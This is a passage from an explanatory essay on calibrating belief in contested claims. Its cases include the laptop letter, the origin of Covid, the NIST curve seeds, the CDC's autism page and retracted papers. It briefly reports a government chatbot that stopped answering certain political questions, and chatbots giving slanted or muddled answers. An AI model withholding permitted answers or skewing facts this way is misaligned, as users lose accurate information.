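The formula rules out a hoax that hundreds of thousands of people knew about, but almost nobody who believes the moon landings were faked needs to claim that so many did. For a hoax with 500 members, the result depends almost entirely on p, the assumed chance that any one member reveals the secret. Physical evidence, such as the moon rocks that scientists around the world have studied, is a better reason to believe the landings were real.

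Grimes answers that in science, everyone who works with the data would have to know about a fraud, because other researchers would expose faked results. This answer works well for vaccines or climate change, but less well for secret government programmes, which managers divide so that few people see the whole. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how such division limits the damage from any one leak.

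The model is also based only on secrets that came out. Grimes admits that this could make his p too high, though he expects his other cautious choices to outweigh it. His own cases also undermine the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory over several years before the scandal broke. In the Tuskegee study, the third case, US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and the doctors published their results in medical journals for decades before enough people paid attention.

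An assistant can still draw on the model by asking how many people would have to know. The absence of any credible insider coming forward is strong evidence against a claim that requires several thousand people to keep a secret for many years, but weak evidence if only twenty would have to know.

### The letter about Hunter Biden's laptop

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that it said had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer, had given the newspaper a copy of the data. Five days later 51 former intelligence officials, including Clapper, signed a public letter saying that the emergence of the emails had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation".

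The letter was more careful than its reputation suggests. The signatories wrote that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and that "we do not have evidence of Russian involvement", but said their experience made them deeply suspicious.

Within days, public accounts of the letter dropped these qualifications and presented its suspicion about who had spread the emails as a finding that they were false. *Politico* reported the letter under the headline "Hunter Biden story is Russian disinfo, dozens of former intel officials say", although the article noted that the signatories had no new evidence. On 22 October, Joe Biden told viewers of the final presidential debate that 50 former intelligence officials had called the accusation a Russian scheme.

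The Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked in 2016 were real, so even proof that Russia had a part in the laptop story would not have shown that anyone had forged the laptop's contents.

The number of signatories added little weight to the suspicion. Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, organised the single text they all signed, and none of them cited any access to the laptop. By Goldman's reasoning, the fifty-first signature adds weight only if that person would have refused to sign had the suspicion been wrong, and the signatories had no way to find out whether it was.

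On the day of the letter, John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said that US agencies had no intelligence to support the claim of Russian disinformation. Ratcliffe was a political ally of Trump and had an obvious reason to say so, but he had access to current intelligence, and officials who knew otherwise could have contradicted him. His denial deserved some weight, probably more than the letter did. The FBI, which had held the laptop since December 2019, told Congress the next day that it had nothing to add to his statement.

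The suspicion of Russian involvement had some basis. In September 2020 the US Treasury had sanctioned Andrii Derkach, a Ukrainian politician who had met Giuliani, and called him a Russian agent. An assistant asked on 20 October might reasonably have put the chance of a significant Russian role at about a quarter. It should also have said that many of the emails were probably genuine, because the Biden campaign had denied a meeting mentioned in one email but had not called the emails forgeries. Most importantly, it should have told the user that the former officials said they had no evidence of Russian involvement.

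Later events fit that answer. In 2022 experts working for the *Washington Post* verified about 22,000 emails from a copy of the drive, though they could not verify most of the data. Prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024, and nobody has publicly shown that Russia was involved. But the assistant's answer would have been reasonable even if investigators had found that it was.

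### The origin of Covid-19

In early 2020, experts' condemnation made a claim look less well supported than it was, the opposite of the effect experts' suspicions had in the laptop case. Twenty-seven scientists wrote in *The Lancet* on 19 February that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" suggesting that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. In March, five virologists wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in *Nature Medicine*, that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

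The *Lancet* statement lumped together several claims with very different priors: that someone had built the virus as a weapon, that researchers had altered a virus and let it escape, and that a worker had caught a natural virus while collecting or studying it. The last of these doesn't require a conspiracy, though hiding it would. Researchers had accidentally caught the related SARS virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

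Peter Daszak, who helped to organise the statement, also had an undeclared interest. He ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. In 2023, a congressional committee released messages showing that some of the *Nature Medicine* paper's authors had privately taken a laboratory escape seriously in February 2020. They say that further evidence changed their minds, but the paper's phrase "not plausible" was stronger than the evidence allowed at the time. The genome could provide evidence against deliberate engineering, but much less about whether a natural virus had first infected a person in a cave, a market or a laboratory.

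For about a year, many journalists and technology companies treated all the laboratory claims as disreputable. From February 2021 until May, when President Biden ordered a new intelligence review, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

US agencies have never agreed on an answer. After the CIA changed its view in January 2025, they stood as follows:

| Body | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
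|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural | Low |
| One other agency | Undecided | None |

In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the evidence is weak, for example because the sources are thin or poorly corroborated. It doesn't mean that the conclusion is improbable. One agency could think a laboratory origin 55% likely and another could think it 80% likely, and both could report low confidence. So an assistant should not turn the CIA's "low confidence" into a probability, or tell a user that the CIA has "confirmed" a laboratory leak.

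An AI assistant should not count each agency's conclusion as a separate vote, because the agencies share much of the same intelligence. The CIA said that it had changed its view after looking again at existing reporting. Rereading old evidence can correct a mistake, but it is weaker evidence than a new discovery. The Chinese government's denials add little, because it would very probably deny an accident whether or not one had happened.

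Published studies have found that many early COVID-19 cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, and that its stalls contained genetic material from susceptible animals. But nobody has found an infected animal there, China has withheld early data, and Wuhan has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 experts, published in 2024, respondents on average gave a natural origin a 77% probability and a research accident 21%.

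A fair answer in the spring of 2020 would have been close to that average. Most new human diseases come from animals, so a natural origin was more likely, perhaps 75 or 80%. An accident was quite possible, and a bioweapon very unlikely. The assistant could have reported the scientists' condemnation and added that it contained almost no evidence about accidents. Even if someone finds the infected animal tomorrow, it will still have been a mistake to call an accident implausible in March 2020.

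### The suspected backdoor in US cryptography standards

The investigation of a suspected NSA plot ended much more clearly in October 2026. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and protect websites. NSA mathematicians had generated many of them in the late 1990s by supplying a starting number, called a seed, which a public procedure scrambled to produce part of the equation. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from. It might have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve that it secretly knew how to break.

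Suspicion grew in 2013, when Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a different standard, one for generating random numbers. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) also cites a report that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA ten million dollars to make that generator the default in its software. Because the agency had done something very similar before, the prior probability of a second backdoor was far from negligible.

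Koblitz and Menezes nevertheless thought a backdoor in the curves highly implausible, and their argument did not rely on trusting the NSA. If one apparently safe curve in a trillion were secretly weak, the NSA could have found one by trying about 280 trillion seeds. But the number of weak curves would then have 63 digits, and outside researchers would have had to miss this family for nearly two decades. The known backdoor depended on a secret number that only the NSA held, whereas anyone clever enough, including Russia and China, could have discovered a weak family of curves, and the US government was using the curves itself.

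Two critics, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, later described a cleverer search that needed a much smaller weak family. Koblitz and Menezes added the objection to their paper and accepted that they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they replied that even this search would almost certainly have been beyond the NSA's computers in 1997.

Meanwhile, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had offered an innocent explanation for the seeds. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Bernstein wrote to Solinas in 2014 to ask where they had come from, and Solinas replied that he had made them by scrambling a humorous English message but no longer remembered its exact words. In the recollection quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and a colleague had written the code.

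Solinas was an excellent witness by most standards. He had the right expertise, was describing his own project and told a slightly embarrassing story that he had no need to invent. After Solinas died in 2023, Valsorda offered a reward for recovering the messages in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. He described the task as one for password crackers and said the inputs were probably English phrases mentioning Jerry, but warned that details might be wrong because memory is fallible. Nobody won the reward in the next three years.

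The NSA made the seeds with an ordinary random number generator, which it started with the time on the computer's clock, and used no English phrases. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an internal Anthropic model found this in under half an hour, after an employee posed the problem without mentioning the phrase theory. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed it by rewriting the procedure and reproducing the seeds, which start from particular seconds in 1997 and 1998.

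This rules out the search that Bernstein and Lange described. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion options. The search needed roughly a trillion times as many. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others, but Valsorda's count of 16 curves more than allows for the skipped seeds.

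Before October 2026, an assistant should have said that a backdoor in the curves was very unlikely, mainly because of the mathematical argument. It should have called the phrase story plausible but unconfirmed, and lowered its credence as searches failed. If it began at 80%, and three years of searching had a 50% chance of finding the phrase if it existed, its credence should have fallen to 67% by 2026, and it should have been more willing to suggest other kinds of input. The failed searches also made it somewhat more likely that Solinas had lied, but they raised the chance of an honest mistake, which was already far more likely, by the same proportion.

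The discovery shows that the NSA did not pick the seeds to plant a weakness, but it does not show that the curves are secure. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that December may affect elliptic curves. If they do, outside researchers missed something important for decades, and one premise of Koblitz and Menezes's argument was weaker than it looked. But a flaw shared by all such curves would have given the NSA no reason to choose one seed over another.

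## When a government agency itself makes the claim

When a government agency makes a startling claim in its own name, people reasonably trust the claim more than a former official's opinion, because agencies are supposed to check what they publish. A particular statement deserves that extra trust only if someone checked it.

"The government says" can refer to four things, which need to be told apart only when they disagree. The office-holder is the politician or appointee in charge, who has opinions like anyone else. The official position is what the agency states in its own name. The staff scientists study the subject for the agency and may privately disagree with its position. The body of evidence is the research, much of it done by people who have never worked for the agency.

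An agency's official position is normally good evidence because specialists have reviewed the research and removed what they can't support. If they would approve a statement 90% of the time when it's true and 5% of the time when it's false, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 18. But if an official who made up his mind years ago orders the agency to publish the statement without a review, he would have done so whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the agency's endorsement is not evidence for the claim.

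Even if a listener sees only a 20% chance that the office-holder bypassed the specialists, the ratio falls from 18 to just under four. It falls this far because the specialists' review stops most false statements, so most of those that appear have skipped it.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency of the United States. The December 2024 version of its *Autism and Vaccines* stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that nobody had found a link with any vaccine ingredient. The agency replaced this text on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025).

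At the top of the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC denies that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is based on evidence. Its reason is that studies "have not ruled out" a link with vaccines given in infancy. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote attributing its retention to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a physician who had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, for health secretary.

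Specialists at two of the CDC's national centres had taken part in every earlier change to the page. CDC officials told CBS News (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*) that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, devised this change without those specialists and then told an employee in the acting director's office to post it. The officials are anonymous and may share a source, but Kennedy himself said in an interview that he had ordered the change. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also fired the previous CDC director, Susan Monarez, within a month of her taking office, after a dispute over vaccines.

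The new page claims that the old statement broke the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. It also accuses health agencies of spreading the statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. The department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called the change a "common-sense update" and said studies had not definitively ruled out a link.

In late November 2025, the four things that "the government says" can refer to stood as follows:

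| | On vaccines and autism |
|---|---|
| Office-holder | Kennedy had long promoted a link |
| Official position | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based |
| Staff scientists | The appointees did not consult the usual specialists, and several former CDC officials objected publicly |
| Body of evidence | More than 40 studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people, found no link |

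The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then said he would support the nominee for CDC director. The revised page still says that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, according to Funk (2026) in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*.

### What the studies found

By November 2025, decades of research had made it very improbable that vaccines cause autism, so the claim that they do was extraordinary even though many people believed it. The new page mentions that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a part. Their belief is weak evidence, because toddlers get several vaccines at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism. Many parents would see the signs appear after a vaccine even if there were no connection.

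Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine most, because it was the subject of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, since retracted. These are some of the main studies of MMR and other vaccines:

| Study | Children | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2002 | 537,000 | Autism with and without MMR | No increase |
| United States, 2013 | About 1,000 | Total antigens (the substances that trigger immunity) from vaccines in the first two years | Same in children with and without autism |
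| Pooled cohort studies, 2014 | 1.25 million | Autism and vaccination | No link |
| Denmark, 2019 | 657,000 | Autism with and without MMR | No increase |
| Denmark, 2025 | 1.2 million | Autism and aluminium from vaccines | No increase |

The rows can't be added into one total, because the pooled analysis includes the 2002 Danish study and some researchers worked on several of the Danish studies. But teams in seven countries using different medical records are much more independent of each other than people who sign the same letter.

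Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* cites a 2019 study in which vaccinated children were 7% less likely to receive an autism diagnosis, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. A 2% increase was therefore "not ruled out", but because about 1% of the children had autism, it would mean roughly two extra cases among 10,000 children. No study of any size could rule out every possible effect. An effect that small also could not explain why the proportion of American eight-year-olds diagnosed with autism rose from one in 150 in 2000 to one in 31 in 2022.

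Jake Scott, a physician, makes the same point in *The CDC Rewrites Its Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*. He argues that nobody can prove that something never happens, and that the new wording presents this limit of logic as real doubt about the evidence. If the CDC required such proof, it could not call anything safe.

The new page does have a fair point about vaccines other than MMR. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, judged the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link with autism. Government reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. The old heading covered every vaccine, including some that few researchers had studied separately. But "inadequate" here means that reviewers found too few good studies of that vaccine, not that a link is as likely as no link. The research on antigens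 and aluminium is also relevant to vaccines that nobody has tested individually.

The research the page cites in favour of a link is much weaker. One study found that parent-reported autism was three times as common in children who had the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month, but government reviewers judged the evidence insufficient. Another found that aluminium in vaccines correlated with the rise in autism, but so do many other things that have become more common since the 1980s. The page's claim that health authorities ignored such studies is wrong, because the page itself describes how reviewers examined and discounted them.

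The most recent study the page cites, the 2025 Danish one, found no increase in any of 50 disorders. The page picks out a supplementary result for children born from 2007 to 2018, in which each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. Even if aluminium has no connection with any of 50 disorders, one or two will look significantly more common by chance, and splitting the children into groups produces more such results. The 67% figure could justify another study, but it is poor evidence that aluminium causes autism.

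Kennedy has also promised new evidence. In April 2025 he announced a large research effort to find the causes of autism by that September. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the effort had yet to produce evidence of a link with vaccines, although President Trump had by then ordered changes to childhood vaccination. When people who expect to find a link search for one and find no evidence, this counts against the link, but only slightly here, because the research was done in private and outsiders don't know how thorough it was.

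An assistant can therefore be almost certain that MMR does not noticeably raise the risk of autism, and slightly less certain about vaccines that have been studied less. The change to the CDC's page should barely affect its confidence in either case.

### How far the distrust should spread

The CDC publishes thousands of pages, and the fact that one bypassed review is little evidence that others, such as the weekly count of measles cases, are unreliable. Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics therefore went too far when he responded that people could no longer trust health information from their government.

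Some of the autism researchers who spoke to The Transmitter drew finer distinctions. Maureen Durkin thought most of the CDC's other information on autism was accurate and helpful. David Mandell said the public could no longer trust what the agency puts out, though highly qualified scientists still worked there. Eric Fombonne would trust a new CDC finding only if its researchers had specified their analysis in advance and released all the data and code.

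Fombonne's conditions would let readers check a finding without trusting the agency, so they are useful to an assistant too. The assistant can reserve them for subjects on which the office-holder has a known opinion and has overridden the staff before, rather than applying them to everything the CDC publishes.

A week after the change, the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases led a joint letter asking the Senate health committee for evidence-based communications (NFID, 2025). The signatories know the subject, but they relied on much the same published studies, so their letter adds little evidence beyond them.

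### An agency that was right to change its position

An assistant that rejected every new government warning about vaccines because of this case would have been wrong in 1999. The previous year, US regulators had licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and the CDC had recommended it. By July 1999, a national system for reporting possible vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of infants with intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The CDC told doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated.

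In October the CDC's outside advisers withdrew the recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market. The CDC's researchers had compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not, and found that it was about 22 times as likely three to 14 days after the first dose. The risk amounted to roughly one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, which shows that the system can detect rare harms when they appear soon after vaccination. Autism takes much longer to diagnose, so researchers have to use large studies to look for a link.

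Several signs distinguish the two changes:

| Sign | RotaShield, 1999 | Autism page, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence prompted the change | Injury reports, then a controlled study | No new study had shown that vaccines cause autism |
| Specialists took part | CDC staff investigated and outside advisers voted | Appointees wrote the text without the usual specialists |
| The claim is specific enough to test | One vaccine, one condition, within two weeks | A link that studies "have not ruled out" |
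| The agency applied one standard to all the evidence | Injury reports led to a study and did not replace it | The page faults large studies for their flaws but relies on weaker ones |
| The people in charge had something to lose | The CDC had to admit that its own recommendation was unsafe | Kennedy had the agency adopt something close to his own view |

No single sign is conclusive. A new minister can correct a mistake that the staff were slow to admit, and a careful review can still reach the wrong answer. But an assistant can look for most of these signs in news reports and the agency's documents without knowing much about the science.

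### Assistants that rank government sites highly

Search engines and assistants often treat a government web address as a mark of reliability. This is sensible when the agency has carried out its usual review, but the address is the same whether or not it has. The CDC's page kept the same title and logo when its content changed between 18 and 20 November 2025.

If an assistant doesn't search and its training text ended before the change, it may tell a user that the CDC denies any link. The underlying science is right, but that is no longer the CDC's position. If the assistant searches and finds the new page, it may repeat the CDC's current position that the question is open, which is scientifically wrong. It might also read the retained heading and miss the text beneath. To avoid these errors, the assistant should give the date of the official position and look up the research separately.

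Many users who ask have not made up their minds. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". KFF also found that when official guidance changes, people online present the change as proof that earlier statements were lies.

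The US government's own chatbot, America.gov, is an extreme case of relying on official sources. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot's developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for CBS News and reported that it got some things right and others wrong. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A user who doubts the CDC's statement and asks America.gov for a second opinion may therefore get the same statement again. On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could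 give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", but an AI limited to his own department's publications could hardly do that.

Official sources also disagree. America.gov, a US government chatbot, at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election, but then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still rejected some of his other claims. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers about that election while others got refusals. A chatbot restricted to government sources may still follow one over another when they conflict, and the government that runs it can also decide which questions it answers.

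### How chatbots handled false claims from foreign governments

Commercial chatbots can reject a government's false claim, at least a foreign government's. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the second question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

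In July 2026 NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR then checked whether each answer began correctly, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and the rest counted as muddled. The chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of the 180 answers. All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

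NPR also collected ordinary results from four search engines and the AI summaries that appeared above the results on three of them. Overall, the summaries debunked most of the false stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from fewer than 15 answers.

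The summaries also failed completely more often than the ordinary search results. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a page of search results passed if it contained even one relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood, whereas a summary gives only one answer. Even with this lenient scoring, the search results failed completely more often than the chatbots.

The test did not establish why summaries did worse than chatbots, but there are some likely reasons. Microsoft said its AI answers are based on search results, so a summary of poor results will probably be poor too. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The chatbots also sometimes assessed who was making a claim. ChatGPT, for example, flagged that the figures for a supposed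 petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. But summaries rarely added even a late warning to a misleading answer.

Such warnings help only if readers reach them. Meta AI wrongly credited the magazine *Le Point* with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The chatbot mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

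Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. A more serious limitation is that all 15 stories were false, so the test could not detect chatbots that wrongly reject true claims. A chatbot that rejected everything it associated with Moscow, Beijing or Tehran, including true statements, would have scored perfectly. The test also doesn't show that chatbots would challenge a false claim from the CDC, which they have much better reason to trust than Russian state media.

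A government's position can also shape an assistant's answers through the text the assistant learns from, even when the assistant never opens an official website. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to state control of the Chinese media and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

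### Whether an assistant may contradict a public health agency

One objection is that a private company has no standing to overrule a public health agency. Voters elect the president who appoints the health secretary, and Congress and the courts can restrain both, but nobody elected the company. If AI models contradicted the CDC whenever their reading of the research differed, a few firms could steer the medical choices of millions of people, and could be wrong.

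The objection is right about decisions. The CDC has the authority to recommend vaccines, and a user who asks which ones it recommends should get the official list. But no election or appointment can determine whether vaccines cause autism. A user who asks about that needs to know both what the agency states and what researchers have found. An assistant should report each accurately, and it can do so without overruling anyone.

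An AI assistant could tell a worried parent that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism, and that a link with other childhood vaccines is very unlikely. It could add that since November 2025 the CDC has said the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, and that the health secretary ordered this change without any new study showing a link. The parent needs the studies to judge the CDC's position, and if the assistant left that position out, the parent might come across it later and conclude that the assistant had hidden it.

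The objection is stronger when little evidence exists outside the agency. In the first week of an outbreak, a health agency may have the only laboratory results and patient records. Its official position is then most of what anyone knows, and an assistant that contradicted it would be guessing. On vaccines and autism, by contrast, most of the evidence is public and much of it comes from other countries, so the assistant can report it regardless of what the CDC currently publishes.

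## Retracted statements and withdrawn papers

A retraction is the withdrawal of a statement or paper by its author, publisher or issuing body. After a retraction, a listener should usually be as confident in the claim as they would have been if nobody had made the statement. The statement no longer supports the claim, but its withdrawal doesn't show that the claim is false. A larger or smaller change in confidence can be justified, depending on the reason for the retraction.

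### How far to move

Suppose a claim has a prior of 10%, and a statement with a likelihood ratio of nine raises it to 50%. The retraction is then new evidence with a ratio of its own. Here are six retractions with made-up probabilities:

| What happens | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness freely takes the statement back | 5% | 45% | 10% |
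| A witness takes it back under threat of prison | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| A journal withdraws a paper because the laboratory mixed up its samples | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| A journal withdraws a paper because the author found no effect and invented one | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| An agency corrects itself after a better study finds no effect | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| Someone edits an agency's page without notice or explanation | 10% | 20% | 33% |

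A threatened witness would probably recant whether or not the statement was true, so the listener learns little from the recantation. In 1633, under threat from the Roman Inquisition, Galileo renounced the view that the Earth moves. His recantation gave astronomers no reason to change their minds. Pressure can also explain the original statement. If a suspect confesses after a long interrogation and recants once free, the confession may be less reliable than the recantation.

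Journals retract some papers for reasons that have little to do with whether the findings are true. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, classified the reasons for about 12,650 retractions, some of which had more than one reason. Errors or unreliable results accounted for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10% and invented or falsified data for 7%. When a journal retracts a duplicate of a sound study, the finding is as likely to be true as before, and an assistant only has to stop counting it twice. But if the data were unreliable, any review or guideline that relied on the paper loses that support too.

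Fraud lowers credence below the prior when it suggests that the author looked for an effect and couldn't find it. An author who invented the data without looking has provided no evidence either way, so the listener should return to the prior.

An agency's correction is decisive when the text being corrected is itself the rule. For example, the French version of one EU directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and a correction changed the minimum to two. When the text makes a factual claim about the world, the correction is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

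A page that changes without explanation is the hardest case. The agency may have found a mistake, a lawyer may have had concerns, or a politician may have ordered the change, as Kennedy did with the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Until the reason is known, an assistant should move its credence only part of the way back to where it was before the original statement. Archived copies can at least show what changed and when.

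### Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine

In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* describing 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders. The parents of eight linked the first symptoms to the MMR vaccine. The researchers did not claim to have proved a link, but Wakefield publicly called for single vaccines instead. Over the next few years, uptake of MMR in England fell from about 92% to 80%.

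In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing a case against vaccine makers, and ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew the suggestion that the vaccine might be responsible. In January 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, and *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper days later. In a 2011 article for the *BMJ*, Deer compared the paper with the children's records. The paper had described all 12 children as previously normal, but five had shown signs of developmental problems before they had the vaccine.

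Even if the 1998 Lancet paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism had been honest, it would have been weak evidence. Toddlers get the vaccine at about the age when symptoms of autism become noticeable, so a clinic could easily find a dozen whose symptoms appeared afterwards by coincidence. A reader in 1998 who thought a link 1% likely and gave the paper a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have raised that probability to about 1.5%. If the large studies that followed had a combined likelihood ratio of 1 to 1,000, the probability would have dropped to 0.0015% by 2010. Removing the retracted paper from the calculation then lowers it to 0.001%.

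An assistant that tells a parent there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism because *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper is giving the weaker of two reasons. Wakefield never recanted, and his supporters believe the medical establishment forced the retraction, so the parent may reply that it did. The stronger reason is the large Danish studies, which would count against a link even if pressure explained everything the journal and his co-authors did.

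### The Surgisphere papers

Two papers on Covid-19 had much better credentials than Wakefield's and were retracted within weeks. Both relied on data from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had gathered patient records from hospitals around the world. The first, on heart disease and blood pressure drugs, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May 2020. The second, published in *The Lancet* on 22 May, reported that among 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, those who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die.

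Three days later the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial. British regulators paused another trial, which was testing whether the drug could protect health workers.

Outside scientists soon noticed that *The Lancet* paper reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded in total. Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data, and on 4 June their authors retracted both papers. The lead author was a Harvard professor, but neither he nor the journals' reviewers had seen the raw records. His credential was relevant to the analysis but was not evidence that the data were real.

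If the paper had raised a reader's confidence from 20% to 70% that the drug increased deaths, the retraction should have returned it to about 20%, because records that may never have existed are not evidence about a drug. For the same reason, supporters of hydroxychloroquine were wrong to treat the retraction as a sign that the drug worked. The day after the retraction, investigators running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that they had found no benefit. In the trial's published results, 27% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, against 25% of those given only usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

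### Elizondo's photograph

Luis Elizondo, the former defence official who campaigns for the release of UFO records, showed a photograph of a supposed giant craft in Washington on 1 May 2025. Some reports called the event a House Oversight Committee meeting, but NorCal Dave, in *UAP Disclosure Fund Presentation with House Oversight Committee, May 2025*, describes it as an advocacy group's symposium with members of Congress.

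Elizondo said that a civilian pilot had taken the picture at 21,000 feet and that it showed a silver object between 600 and 1,000 feet across. Tangermann reports in *A Military Whistleblower Showed a Photo of an Allegedly Huge “Disc-Shaped” Object* that Elizondo added he could not vouch for the picture. Reddit users soon matched it to two circular fields in Colorado, the darker of which looked like the shadow of the lighter one.

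Elizondo did not clearly withdraw the claim. He replied that he had received the photograph that morning, that nobody had vetted it and that the dimensions had come from the pilot. He wrote that he was always the first to admit mistakes, but that this was "not one of those times". NDTV's *Massive 1,000-Foot UFO Found In US?* reports that he admitted he was wrong, but in the statement it quotes, he wrote only that pilots need somewhere to report what they see, whether it turns out to be "a cloud, a balloon, a tennis shoe, or a UAP". An assistant should not tell users that he retracted the claim.

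He had been more forthcoming in 2024, after showing a different photograph of a supposed mothership. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Four Corners*, he thanked the public for finding a logical explanation and said he had been told the picture was properly vetted.

The 2025 photograph's match with the fields should lower an assistant's credence that it shows a craft to nearly zero. Whether Elizondo conceded makes almost no difference, because the match is much stronger evidence than anything he could say about the photograph. Credence in the broader claim that such craft exist should return to what it was before he showed the picture. His next photograph deserves less weight than these two did, especially if he again relies on someone else's account of it.

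### Why people keep believing withdrawn claims

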